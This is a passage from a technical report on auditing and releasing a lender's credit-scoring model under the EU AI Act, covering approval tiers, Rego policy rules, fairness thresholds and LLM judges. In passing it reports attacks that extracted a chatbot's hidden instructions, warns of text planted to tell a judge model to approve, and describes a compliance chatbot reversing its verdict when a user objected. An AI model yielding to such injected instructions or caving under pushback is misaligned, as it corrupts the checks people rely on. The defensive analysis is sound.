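The response depends on how serious the signal is. In the lowest tier, the pipeline retests the system automatically within four hours. The middle tier adds a manual review of the risks within 48 hours. A new ability leads to a full reassessment. The designers chose these deadlines by judgement, so another organisation would have to set its own.

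The lender could adapt the tiers to credit scoring. If applicants' average income shifts, the pipeline reruns the release tests on recent data. If the approval rate for under-25s has moved by more than five percentage points, the validator investigates within two days. If ranking accuracy has fallen below the declared 78 per cent, the model goes through full validation again.

Automated signals can work well for changes in the inputs. Afdideh and colleagues compared batches of patients from one hospital with batches from another. With at least 500 patients per batch, their signal detected the change of hospital every time and raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. It missed some changes when batches were smaller. The lender receives about 550 applications a day, so it might spot a similarly large shift within a day or so.

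The signal does not detect changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If a recession makes people with the same incomes and debts more likely to default, the applications still look normal, and the lender finds out months later, when borrowers stop paying.

AEGIS also separates the decision on a new version from the alarm on the version in use. It can approve the new version, approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review or reject it, and the alarm can accompany any of these decisions. In one staged test, the new version passed while the alarm went off for the one in use, which was a reason to release the new version sooner. If the new version also fails, neither releasing it nor keeping the current one is safe, so the lender would have to return to an earlier version that still works or have underwriters assess applications by hand.

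### Approving first, reviewing later or reviewing a sample

In *Governance-as-Code*, people can approve an AI system's actions beforehand, review them later by a deadline, or review only a sample of them. The lender can use all three modes for changes to its pipeline.

Requiring approval before a change goes live suits changes that the lender can't fully undo or has never made before, such as adding a data source. It is the only mode that can stop a change before it causes harm, but every change has to wait for the approver.

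Reviewing a change after it goes live suits changes that the lender can undo before they do much damage. A longer review deadline lets a fault affect more people. With 550 applications a day, a faulty change affects about 1,100 people if the reviewer finds the fault after two days, and 7,700 if it takes two weeks. A missed deadline also needs a consequence, such as the pipeline automatically restoring the previous version, because otherwise the review may never happen.

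Sampling suits frequent, similar changes that carry little risk. The validator might read one in ten of the library updates that passed every test. This can show whether the automated checks are working in general, but the other nine go live unread. The sample also has to be large enough. The chatbot's team read 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, and *Governance-as-Code* found that this was far too few to detect a five per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence.

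### Predicting which changes will cause trouble

Large software companies have enough past failures to predict which changes are risky. Meta (2025) uses Diff Risk Score, a fine-tuned version of its Llama language model, to estimate how likely a code change is to cause an incident in production. The tool reads the change and information about it, and highlights the risky passages. Meta credits the score with helping to eliminate the major code freezes it used to impose, when developers could not release changes, with minimal impact on customers. This is Meta's own assessment, and the result also depends on the other tests each change must pass.

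Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, studied the same problem at Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video. On Prime Video's data and a public collection of software changes, the best model caught an average of 83 per cent of the risky changes. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of warnings that are correct, was 0.81, which implies that roughly four in five warnings were correct. The complexity of the code's structure was a much better predictor than the number of lines added or deleted, which was noisy.

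A model like this would still fail to flag about one in six risky changes. A low score is therefore a reason to spend less reviewer time on a change, but not to skip the automated tests.

The lender couldn't train such a model on its own releases, because twelve a year might include only one or two failures, far too few to learn from. It might get some use from a risk score for the 300 smaller changes, most of which are ordinary software. But the score would reflect the kinds of failure in its training data. A version that wrongly refuses young applicants doesn't crash anything, so a tool trained on outages wouldn't learn to flag it.

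### The lender's decision table

The lender can combine these considerations in a table for staff to consult before they build a change. The legal column gives only the likely position because the Commission's guidelines could alter it.

| Change | Main concern | Likely position under the EU AI Act | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining with the same algorithm and inputs, and all results within agreed limits | Familiar and easy to replace, but affects every applicant | Not substantial if the initial assessment covered it | Automated checks, then a short approval before release; no new validation |
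| New input: bank transactions | Unfamiliar data that may affect some groups more than others | Probably substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance | Data sign-off and new validation, then approval before release |
| New customer group: people who moved to the country in the past year | The model has no repayment records for them | Unclear; may modify the intended purpose | Compliance officer checks the purpose; new validation; approval; staged release |
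| Cut-off raised from 600 to 610 | 6,000 more refusals a year | Unclear; depends on what the assessment covered and the effect on compliance | Simulation on past applications, then approval; validator joins if any group's rate moves beyond its limit |
| Urgent fix | Delay causes harm, but so does a bad repair | Probably maintenance if compliance is unaffected | Return to an approved version if that helps; otherwise approval first, or an emergency override with review within two days |

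Even if the approver has accepted the limits in advance, the lender has reason to keep a short monthly approval for retraining. Each version decides about 16,700 applications, and the automated checks can't measure the most important outcome, defaults, until months later. The approver can concentrate on results that came close to a limit and on any change since the original reference version.

A plan could also cover adding bank transactions, as Fibresolve's plan covered additional inputs. The lender would have to specify which transaction data it will use and what the new version must achieve. It probably doesn't know enough to do so before its first experiments, which is why the table lists the change as needing full validation.

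It is harder to decide whether adding the new customer group is a substantial change. CERRE considers it safe to assume that moving a system from one of the Act's listed high-risk uses to another is substantial, but finds it unclear whether widening a single use is, as here, where the system is still used for credit scoring. The practical risk is still high, because underwriters have assessed these applicants by hand until now and the model has not been trained on data about them. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider further analysis and review their existing controls when they extend a model beyond its original application.

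The cut-off is the easiest change to test. The lender can apply the new cut-off to last year's 200,000 applications and count the extra refusals in each age group before the change goes live. The lender approved all 6,000 people in this example under the old cut-off, so many of them will have a repayment record.

For an urgent fix, the lender should first find out whether the fault is in the model. If the June version is wrongly refusing people and the May version did not, restoring the May version, which is already approved, solves the problem. If a branch is sending monthly income in the annual-income field, the May version will produce the same errors. The lender can send that branch's applications to underwriters while the team repairs the feed, so that the approver has time to review the repair properly.

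## Turning requirements into automated checks

In the lender's table, the model retrained each month goes through automated checks before the approver sees it. Most of these checks start as a sentence in a law, which someone has to turn into code.

### From legal duty to stored evidence

Nweke and Yeng, whose design Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, divide the work into four steps: obligation, control, check and evidence. For the lender, the steps might look like this:

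1. Obligation: Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for possible bias, and Article 9 requires it to test against limits it has defined beforehand.
2. Control: the lender's policy forbids any version that would cut the approval rate for applicants under 25 by more than five percentage points.
3. Check: a script scores the same recent applications with the old and new versions and compares the approval rates. If it used different applications for each version, a change in who applied could look like a change in the model.
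4. Evidence: the pipeline stores the result with the limit, the reason for the limit, the time, and digests of the model and data.

The second step can leave out much of what was in the first. The lender's control compares each version with the one before, so it can't detect a bias that both share. If the May version treats young applicants unfairly, a June version that treats them the same way will pass. The lender needs another control to detect this, such as a limit on the gap between younger and older applicants with similar finances.

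In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) applied these steps to a credit-scoring model, using a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. They wrote the controls in OSCAL, a format that the US standards institute NIST developed for security controls, and added 16 fields for AI. Three of these fields specify the limit, the reason for it, and whether a failure blocks the pipeline, sends a warning or is only logged. Three controls tested the data before training, and two tested the finished model. The data failed the age check because the ratio between the age groups' rates was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50. In blocking mode, this failure would have stopped the training.

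The result for gender is harder to interpret. The minimum ratio was 0.80, and the results table reports a pass at 0.818. But the text gives rates of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.787, which is a fail. These also appear to be the wrong rates to compare. The dataset labels 30 per cent of borrowers as bad risks, so rates this close to 30 per cent must be the shares of bad risks. The shares of good risks are 64.84 and 72.32 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.897 and a comfortable pass. The same data can therefore pass or fail depending on which outcome the script counts, and the control has to specify this. (Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software.)

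### A rule in Rego

Policy as code means writing such controls in a machine-readable language and evaluating them with a separate program, called a policy engine. The engine receives facts about a release and returns a decision, such as allow or deny. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) examined 399 projects and found that 62 per cent of the policy files were for one engine, Open Policy Agent, whose rules are written in a language called Rego. Because the rules are separate from the training code, the compliance officer can edit a limit without changing the model, and the version history shows who edited it.

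The lender's rule on young applicants could look like this:

```rego
package lender.release

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.results.digest == input.candidate.digest
    is_number(input.results.under_25_fall)
    input.results.under_25_fall <= data.limits.under_25_fall
}
```

- `package lender.release` gives the rule an address, which the pipeline uses when it asks for a decision.
- `default allow := false` makes refusal the answer unless the conditions below hold. Without this line, as Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* explains, a missing field would leave `allow` undefined, and the outcome would depend on how the pipeline handles an empty answer.
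- `allow if {` opens the list of conditions. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, Rego joins the lines inside the braces with AND, so a single failure blocks the release.
- The first condition compares the digest of the model that the script tested with the digest of the version awaiting release. This stops the June version from going live on the May version's results.
- The second condition requires the result to be a number. If the script crashes and writes "null", meaning no value, the last condition alone would let the model through, because Rego ranks null below every number and so treats it as less than five.
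- The last condition compares the fall with the limit. `input` is what the pipeline sends with this request, and `data` is what the lender has already stored in the engine. The limit is in `data` so that the training job can't supply its own.
- The closing brace ends the rule.

For the June version, the fall is seven points and the limit is five, so `allow` stays false and the pipeline stops.

Many policies instead list reasons to refuse, which makes it easier for a gap in the data to go unnoticed. Open Policy Agent's documentation includes a rule meant to refuse users whose location isn't on an approved list. The rule puts the user's name in its error message, so if the name is missing, Rego can't build the message and the rule doesn't refuse the user. A newer way of writing messages avoids this by printing "undefined" in place of the name.

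Butt and colleagues, in another design that Nirujan and colleagues describe, make the pipeline fail closed at every stage, from data preparation to operation.

The rule doesn't check whether the number it receives is correct. If the script counts withdrawn applications as refusals, the engine will apply the limit to a wrong figure. The lender should therefore test the script on a few applications that someone has counted by hand. It should also test the rule with invented results, to confirm that a fall of 4.9 points passes and that a fall of 5.1, a missing value and a result for a different model all fail.

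### What each kind of check can show

| Family | Example at the lender | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality and lineage | No impossible incomes; a recorded source for every file | The data have the expected form and the lender can trace them | Whether the incomes are true; whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Performance | Ranking accuracy on loans held back from training | The version ranks past borrowers as well as the lender has declared | How well it will rank borrowers in a recession |
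| Fairness | Approval rates by age group | The gaps are within the limits for the groups tested | Whether the gaps are justified; how groups that nobody recorded fare |
| Robustness | Scoring applications again after changing each income by 1 per cent | Small changes rarely reverse a decision | The effect of changes that nobody tried |
| Security | Comparing software libraries with lists of known flaws | No library has a listed flaw | Unknown flaws; tampering with data before they reached the lender |
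| Documentation | A complete file whose figures match the registry | The required sections exist and the numbers agree | Whether the description is accurate |

Data checks are inexpensive, and the lender can run them before paying to train a model. Some do more than look for empty fields. One tool that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed estimates how easily someone could re-identify the people in a dataset. Another method traces a shift in the data to its likely cause, which could help the lender tell whether applicants' incomes have really fallen or a branch has started reporting monthly income instead of annual income.

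Lineage checks often rely on digests. Several designs combine the digests of the data, scripts, settings and model into one, so that a change to any file changes the combined digest. This can prove that nobody has altered the files since the lender recorded them, but not that they were correct at the time, because a dataset full of errors also has a valid digest.

When a fairness check fails, the repair can affect the other checks. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues gave each training record a weight, calculated as follows:

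weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

In the German data, 31 per cent of borrowers are women and 70 per cent are good risks. If gender and risk were unrelated, 21.7 per cent of borrowers would be women who are good risks, but the actual share is 20.1 per cent. Each of these women therefore gets a weight of about 1.08, so her record counts slightly more in training. With the weights, the gap between the model's rates for men and women was 1.2 percentage points, and accuracy was 79.5 per cent, above the minimum of 70. But the team had corrected for gender and left age for a later round, although the results table shows that gender passed and age failed. The lender should rerun every check after a repair, including those that passed.

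Robustness and security results depend heavily on what the testers try. *Governance-as-Code* tested the safety filter of a system that writes marketing copy. The filter blocked 99.2 per cent of openly harmful outputs but let through 34 per cent of 150 misleading claims that were technically true.

### Checking that a document is true

Many compliance checks verify only that a document exists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists 66 ways to verify that a system meets the Act: 13 tests of how the system behaves and 53 controls on the organisation's processes. One control is to make sure that standard documentation about the model "is available and maintained", and another is to assess whether datasheets describing the data are accessible.

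Controls like these have a purpose, since no test of a model can reveal who is responsible for it. But they easily shrink to a yes-or-no check. Suppose the lender's documentation states that the model ranks borrowers correctly 78 per cent of the time. The pipeline could check this in three ways:

- It can check that the accuracy field isn't empty. Any number will pass.
- It can compare the figure with the one in the model registry. This catches a document that nobody has updated, but not an error in the registry.
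- It can run the model on held-back loans and calculate the accuracy again. This tests the claim itself, as long as the loans resemble the lender's current business.

The second check is useless if the pipeline copies the accuracy figure from the registry into the document, because the two figures will always match. The lender then has to recalculate the accuracy to find an error.

*Governance-as-Code* gives an example of an existence check that passed despite a problem with the training data. One of its criteria requires that the supplier of the underlying language model has published a summary of the data used to train it. The advisory chatbot passed because the summary existed. But the chatbot's own team had trained the model further on 42,000 examples, a third of them from a contractor with no documented quality process, and a different criterion had to catch that problem.

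Some statements have no figure to recalculate. If the documentation claims that underwriters understand the score, a person has to ask some of them. Software can still help keep such statements current. Nirujan and colleagues describe a tool that links each part of a model's documentation to the related code and prompts developers to write documentation while they work.

### The governance-as-code study

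*Governance-as-Code*, which appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act and a few related duties into 43 criteria that either pass or fail. They are Rego rules for Open Policy Agent, in six modules:

| Module | Criteria | When it runs | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | Before deployment | Sources and versions of training data and searchable documents |
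| Risk registry | 8 | Before deployment | Changes that call for a new look at the risks |
| Robustness testing | 9 | At the deployment gate | Resistance to attacks and deception |
| Output monitoring | 5 | At the deployment gate | Bias in generated text; marking text as AI-generated |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | In use | Which actions people approve, review or sample |
| Audit logging | 7 | In use | Complete records that reveal tampering |

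The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, so the designers needed a way to choose a pass mark. They use this formula:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated loss)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is how far below that claim a version may fall. The floor is an external minimum, such as a published benchmark or, eventually, a harmonised standard. Suppose the lender claims that 97 per cent of its decisions stay the same when incomes change by 1 per cent. If it tolerates a loss of two points and the floor is 90 per cent, the threshold is 95 per cent. If it tolerates ten points, the subtraction gives 87 per cent, which is below the floor, so the threshold is 90 per cent.

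The provider chooses both the baseline and the tolerated loss, so a modest claim makes the test easy to pass. Only the floor prevents this, but a lender may struggle to find a published benchmark that fits its applicants.

A chatbot's answers have no approval rate, so the designers test them for bias by sending the same request many times and varying only a detail about the user, such as age band or income bracket. They measure eight features of the answers, including how strongly each recommends something, how often it hedges and how difficult it is to read. The system passes only if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the groups on any feature, after a correction for testing eight features at once.

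The designers tested the framework on two systems that companies were already using. The advisory chatbot is high-risk, while the marketing system, which produces 3,500 items a day, is subject to lighter duties under the Act. For comparison, lawyers and engineers audited both by hand. They confirmed eight problems in the chatbot and four in the marketing system, and the automated criteria reproduced all twelve findings.

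Besides the unreviewed index and prompt changes and the tiny sample of answers that people read, the chatbot's problems included these:

- Nobody recorded the setting that controls how random each answer is, so the team couldn't explain why two identical questions got contradictory advice.
- The team had never tested the chatbot against attacks. In a suite of 200, 23 per cent succeeded in extracting its hidden instructions and 8 per cent in eliciting prohibited advice.
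- Its answers differed significantly between groups of users on three of the eight features, most strongly in how they presented risk and how firmly they recommended something.
- The risk register listed 14 risks, but none covered an ability to reason about regulations in several steps, which the model had gained from its extra training.

The marketing system's texts lacked the machine-readable mark that the Act requires. This was one of three problems across the two systems that could lead to a fine. The others were missing human oversight and missing continuous risk management.

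Auditing the chatbot took 72 hours by hand and 18 with the framework, including 14 that people spent reviewing failures the software had flagged. The full set of checks before deployment added about 45 minutes to the chatbot's pipeline. Robustness tests took 32 of those minutes, and they can run in the background while the release is on hold.

These results are good, but they cover only two systems and come from the framework's own designers. The designers also decided what counted as a failure, based on their reading of the Act, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree. They don't report how many false alarms the criteria raised, or whether they wrote the criteria before they knew the manual audit's findings. If they wrote them afterwards, a perfect match would be much less impressive. The 18 hours also exclude the time spent writing the rules.

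The designers' main principle is to declare every limit, but the paper gives no values for the chatbot's robustness threshold. The team had never run robustness tests, so it is also unclear what baseline it could have claimed. The study is fairly good evidence that software can speed up an audit, but weaker evidence that the same criteria would find the problems in a system nobody has audited by hand.

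### Can "appropriate" become a number?

The main objection to automating these requirements is that words like "appropriate" and "acceptable" don't specify a threshold such as 95 per cent. Whoever writes the rule has to choose the number, and a passed check then makes that choice look like a legal finding. Nirujan and colleagues found that people can interpret the same principle differently, and that governance frameworks rarely agree on which principle should take priority when two conflict.

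*Governance-as-Code* replies that somebody chooses a number in any case. An auditor who decides that a system is robust enough has some limit in mind, even if nobody writes it down. If the provider records the number and the reason for it, an assessor can at least contest them.

In the German credit example, the stated reason for the minimum ratio of 0.80 between men and women is the four-fifths rule, which a US employment agency published in 1978. A European supervisor could reasonably ask why an American rule about hiring should set the limit for lending in Europe. If the policy contained only "0.80", she would have much less basis for questioning it. The minimum for age was a looser 0.50, and the paper gives no reason for the difference.

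The reply is partly convincing, but people can contest a number only if they can see it. A refused applicant can't look at the lender's evidence store. Many providers also assess their own systems, so the first outsider to read the limits may be a regulator investigating a complaint. The lender can partly make up for this by requiring its independent validator to agree to each limit before the first test. Even then, as *Governance-as-Code* warns, a pass certifies only that the system meets the criteria in the code.

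Combining many results into one score makes the choices harder to see. In *Audit-as-code*, Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) propose a pipeline that returns pass, warn or block. Its readiness score is the lower of two ratings, one for how well the organisation can trace a decision and one for how well it can explain it, so a high rating cannot offset a low one. A system rated 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.4, whereas an average would give 0.65. Some failures, such as leaking personal data, block the release whatever the score. The design is a proof of concept, and organisations would have to adapt it to their own pipelines.

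Rules in code also go out of date when the law changes. Both *Governance-as-Code* and the OSCAL study assumed the original start date of August 2026 for the high-risk duties. A rule that blocks releases too early does little harm, but one that misses a new duty could do a lot of harm, so each rule needs an owner and a next review date.

### Online compliance checkers

These checks depend on the organisation already knowing which duties apply to it. Many free online tools are meant to identify those duties, and *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve of them. Eight use questionnaires, two use chat, and two analyse documents or a model's test results.

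The tools cover the classification of a system much better than the duties that follow. Ten of the twelve cover the rules on prohibited practices and high-risk classification. Each of Articles 9 to 15 is covered by only four or five tools, and by none of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers. The lender could use such a tool to learn that credit scoring is high-risk, but would learn very little about what to test.

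Tao and colleagues don't give an overall accuracy rate, because the correct legal answer often depends on details that a short scenario leaves out, but they did find clear errors. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public places. A private company that answered truthfully got the wrong result and could continue only by answering falsely. None of the twelve tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

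The researchers also ran six scenarios through the eight questionnaires and analysed the resulting 48 reports. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may", compared with 13 to 23 per cent in collections of mostly scientific text. Some hedging is appropriate in legal advice, but the reports often did not identify which missing fact would settle the matter. Sentences with words such as "must" or "need" usually restated a duty without explaining how to meet it.

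The lender could use such a tool when it first considers a use case, to give its compliance officer a starting point. A result based only on the developer's own answers shouldn't count as a passed check.

### Language models as judges

One of the chat tools wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker first answered "prohibited" and changed its answer to "high-risk" when the user objected.

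The same weaknesses matter inside a pipeline, where teams increasingly use language models to assess text that simple rules can't. The lender might use one to check whether each refusal letter gives the applicant the real reason for the decision. This check is useful and would take people a long time.

A supplier can change the model behind a service without telling its customers. Suppose the lender requires 95 per cent of letters to pass, and the judge passes 96 per cent in May and 91 per cent in June. The letters may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter, and the lender can't tell which from the scores alone. As with the payslip reader, the lender should ask for a fixed version and keep rerunning the same examples, here a hundred letters that its staff have graded, to see whether the judge has changed. It should also record the judge's version with every result.

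The order in which the judge reads texts can also affect its verdict. Suppose the lender uses it to compare 200 pairs of letters, each with one letter from an old template and one from a new template. The judge picks the new letter in 120 pairs when it comes first, but in only 90 when it comes second. A team that tried only one order would report that the new template won either 60 or 45 per cent of the time, depending on the order. The lender should run each pair in both orders and count a preference only if the judge picks the same letter both times.

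Repeated attempts also make a wrong approval more likely. If a judge wrongly passes a bad document one time in five, and each attempt is independent, a developer who may try five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting it through. The pipeline should therefore record every attempt and require a change to the document before allowing another. The document may also contain text that works as an instruction to the judge, such as a sentence telling it to approve.

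Simple measurements avoid some of these problems. *Governance-as-Code* counts hedging words and calculates reading difficulty, and both measures always give the same result for the same text. They are cruder than a good judge, and the designers accept that their eight features will miss any bias they don't measure.

A judge is safer when it selects cases for people to review. Nirujan and colleagues describe a monitoring system for medical imaging in which a language model extracts the diagnosis from a radiologist's report. The system compares this diagnosis with the imaging AI's output, and clinical staff can review the cases where the two disagree. The lender could similarly send a person every letter that the judge fails. That person should also read a sample of the letters that pass, because otherwise nobody would notice if the judge had become too lenient.

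## Setting thresholds and sample sizes

The lender's rule on young applicants compares one number with a limit of five percentage points. That number comes from a sample of applicants, and a different sample would have given a slightly different one. An automated check can therefore block a sound model because the sample was unlucky (a false alarm), or pass a bad model because the sample was lucky (a miss). The limit alone doesn't determine how likely these errors are, because their rates also depend on the sample size and on how far the model's true figure is from the limit.

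Banks estimate a daily trading loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred, and supervisors test the estimate by counting the exceptions over 250 days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists the error rates for each cut-off. If supervisors reject models with five or more exceptions, they have a 10.8 per cent chance of rejecting an accurate model and a 12.8 per cent chance of accepting one that fails on three days in a hundred. With a cut-off of seven, the chances are 1.4 and 37.5 per cent. No cut-off kept both errors low, so the Committee uses three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, five to nine is amber, and ten or more is red. In the amber zone, supervisors should encourage the bank to provide more information before they act.

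### A fairness check with a limit of 0.8

Suppose the lender requires the approval rate for applicants over 60 to be at least 0.8 of the rate for younger applicants, which is 50 per cent. The check takes n people from each group and calculates:

gap = b − 0.8 × a

standard error = √{[b(1 − b) + 0.64 × a(1 − a)] ÷ n}

Here b is the approval rate for the over-60s, a is the rate for younger applicants, and 0.64 is 0.8 squared. The model passes if the gap is zero or more. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's gap and the true gap.

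If the true ratio is 0.85 and the model approves 50 per cent of the comparison group, it approves 42.5 per cent of the over-60s, which is 2.5 points above the 40 per cent needed for a ratio of 0.8. With 200 people per group, the standard error of that margin is 4.5 points, so the sample ratio often falls below 0.8 by chance. With 2,000 per group, the standard error is 1.4 points.

| True ratio | 200 per group | 2,000 per group |
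|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (sound) | Blocked 29% of the time | Blocked 4% of the time |
| 0.80 (exactly at the limit) | Blocked 50% of the time | Blocked 50% of the time |
| 0.75 (bad) | Passes 29% of the time | Passes 4% of the time |

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and large enough for the normal curve to apply, and that the applicants are independent. The last assumption often fails. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the model will be used on new people. Similarly, the lender shouldn't count someone who applies five times as five applicants.

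Adding younger applicants hardly helps. With 200 over-60s and 15,000 younger people, the check still blocks the sound model 24 per cent of the time, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If about 1,000 over-60s apply each month, the lender needs two months of applications to reach 2,000. But the lender can measure approval rates without knowing who repaid, so it can run the new version on last year's 12,000 over-60s straight away, as long as this year's applicants are similar. For a narrower group, such as self-employed women over 60, a full year of applications may include only a couple of hundred people.

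The US hiring rules behind the 0.8 limit apply it less rigidly than many of the scripts that borrow it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four-fifths might not show adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. A ratio above four-fifths can still show adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculated that applying the rule mechanically can lead to large errors, both false alarms and missed cases, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that the ratio isn't an appropriate statistic for establishing unintentional discrimination in US law. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, found a ratio of 0.774 in one of 34 comparisons, but treated it as a screening result because the test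 used only 24 invented profiles.

### Confidence bounds

The lender can reduce misses by requiring a confidence bound, not just the estimate, to meet the limit. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives an interval around the observed ratio, which widens as the sample shrinks. For an observed ratio of 0.85, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.67 to 1.03 with 200 people per group and 0.79 to 0.91 with 2,000.

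If a model passes only when the gap minus 1.645 standard errors is at least zero, a model exactly at the limit passes 5 per cent of the time. Under this rule, with 2,000 people per group, the bad model almost never passes, but the check now blocks the sound model about 45 per cent of the time. For the sound model to pass 80 per cent of the time, the check would need about 4,000 people per group.

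The opposite rule blocks a model only if there is strong evidence that it is below the limit. With 200 people per group, the bad model then passes 86 per cent of the time, and it would pass more often with a smaller sample. The fairness criterion in *Governance-as-Code* has the same weakness. It requires no significant difference between groups, so a provider could make passing easier by sending fewer than the 500 queries the designers used.

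The two rules give the lender three zones like the Basel Committee's. With 2,000 people per group, a ratio above about 0.85 passes automatically, one below about 0.75 blocks the release, and anything in between goes to the approver. With 200 per group, the middle zone runs from about 0.65 to 0.95, so the approver would see most results. That is inconvenient, but 200 people per group are too few to estimate the ratio more precisely.

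### Running many checks at once

If each of 20 independent checks has a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one blocks a sound model is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ = 33 per cent

About four of the lender's twelve monthly versions would fail by chance each year. This failure rate is usually lower when checks measure similar things, because they tend to fail together, and it can't exceed 40 per cent however the checks are related.

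The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall rate by the number of checks. For 5 per cent overall, each of the 20 checks may raise a false alarm only 0.25 per cent of the time. The cost is more misses. With 2,000 people per group, the fairness check would have to let through ratios down to about 0.77, and the bad model would pass 24 per cent of the time instead of 4. The Holm correction, which *Governance-as-Code* uses for its eight fairness features, is somewhat less wasteful. It holds the smallest of the eight p-values to an eighth of the overall rate, the next to a seventh, and so on. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.)

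The lender doesn't need the correction to limit misses if it already demands a confidence bound on every check. A model that is bad on one measure must still pass the check for that measure, and has at most a 5 per cent chance of doing so.

Another remedy is to repeat a failed check once and block the model only if the check fails again. The repeat must use new applicants, because the same ones would give the same result. This cuts the combined false-alarm rate for the 20 checks from 33 per cent to under 1 per cent. But it also gives a bad model two chances to pass, so a miss rate of 4 per cent rises to about 8 per cent.

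### Comparing the new version with the current one

The lender can get more out of a sample by scoring the same people with both versions. If u is the share of applicants whom only the May version approves, and v the share whom only the June version approves, then:

fall = u − v

standard error = √{[u + v − (u − v)²] ÷ n}

Suppose that among 1,000 applicants under 25, u is 10 per cent and v is 3 per cent. The fall is seven points, with a standard error of 1.1. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.8 to 9.2 points, so the true fall is probably above the five-point limit but could be slightly below it. Using different applicants for each version would nearly double the standard error, and the lender would need about 3.6 times as many people to get the same precision.

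*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired sign test for results that are either right or wrong. The test ignores cases where both versions do equally well. Suppose the May and June versions disagree about 100 past loans, and the June version is right about 60 of them. If the two versions were equally accurate, the June version would be right about at least 60 of the 100 only 2.8 per cent of the time, so it is probably better.

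The drawback is that small declines can accumulate, as with the half-point losses in ranking accuracy. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They compared each update only with the last approved version and allowed a loss of up to five points on either of two accuracy measures. When the developer submitted slightly worse models each time, both measures ended up well below their starting values. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every earlier approved version controlled the decline.

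In a second simulation, the proposed models first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing proposals only with the original model did worst, because after the early improvements almost any proposed model could beat it. The lenient comparison with the latest version gave the best average performance, so the stricter policies lowered average performance. Both simulations assumed a stable population of patients, but a lender can't count on a stable population of borrowers in a recession.

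### How long a staged release takes

Suppose 2 per cent of loans approved by the current model default, and the lender wants to know whether the new one raises this to 3 per cent. The number of loans needed on the new model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ k] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₁ is 0.03, p₀ is 0.02, and k is the number of loans on the old model for each loan on the new one. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The formula assumes that the lender assigns applications to the two models at random and analyses the results once, at the end.

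With 10 per cent of traffic on the new model, k is 9 and n is about 2,450. The lender makes about 274 loans a day, about 27 of them through the new model, so the trial takes about 90 days. If the lender counts defaults in the first year of each loan, it must then wait another year, so it gets the result after about 15 months. By then it will have trained 15 newer versions of the model.

An even split would need about 3,800 loans on each model and take only 28 days, but it would expose more borrowers to the unproven version. If the lender keeps the 10 per cent share and stops after a month, it will have about 820 loans on the new model. That is enough to detect a doubling of defaults to about 4 per cent, but not a much smaller rise.

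The lender can detect a change in approval rates much sooner. One week at 10 per cent gives about 385 applications, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of seven or eight percentage points. Missed first payments also appear early, though the lender would have to confirm from past loans that they predict defaults.

Staff will want to look at the results every day, and stopping at the first significant difference makes false alarms much more common. Feng and colleagues avoid this with group sequential tests, which divide the permitted error among the interim looks using a rule fixed in advance. Each look then requires stronger evidence than a single final analysis would.

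### How many outputs people need to read

Suppose staff review a sample of the lender's refusal letters, of which it sends about 8,300 a month. If 5 per cent are faulty, the number they must read for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one faulty letter is:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − 0.05) = 58.4, so 59 letters

The required sample size is the same for 8,300 letters or 8 million, provided the sample is random and a small part of the total. This assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they miss one in five, they need to read 74 letters.

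*Governance-as-Code* says the chatbot team's 50 answers a day were far too few, but doesn't give the sample size it required. If 5 per cent of answers are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one faulty answer. The criticism makes more sense if the aim was to measure the fault rate rather than to find a faulty answer.

Measuring a rate takes many more answers:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

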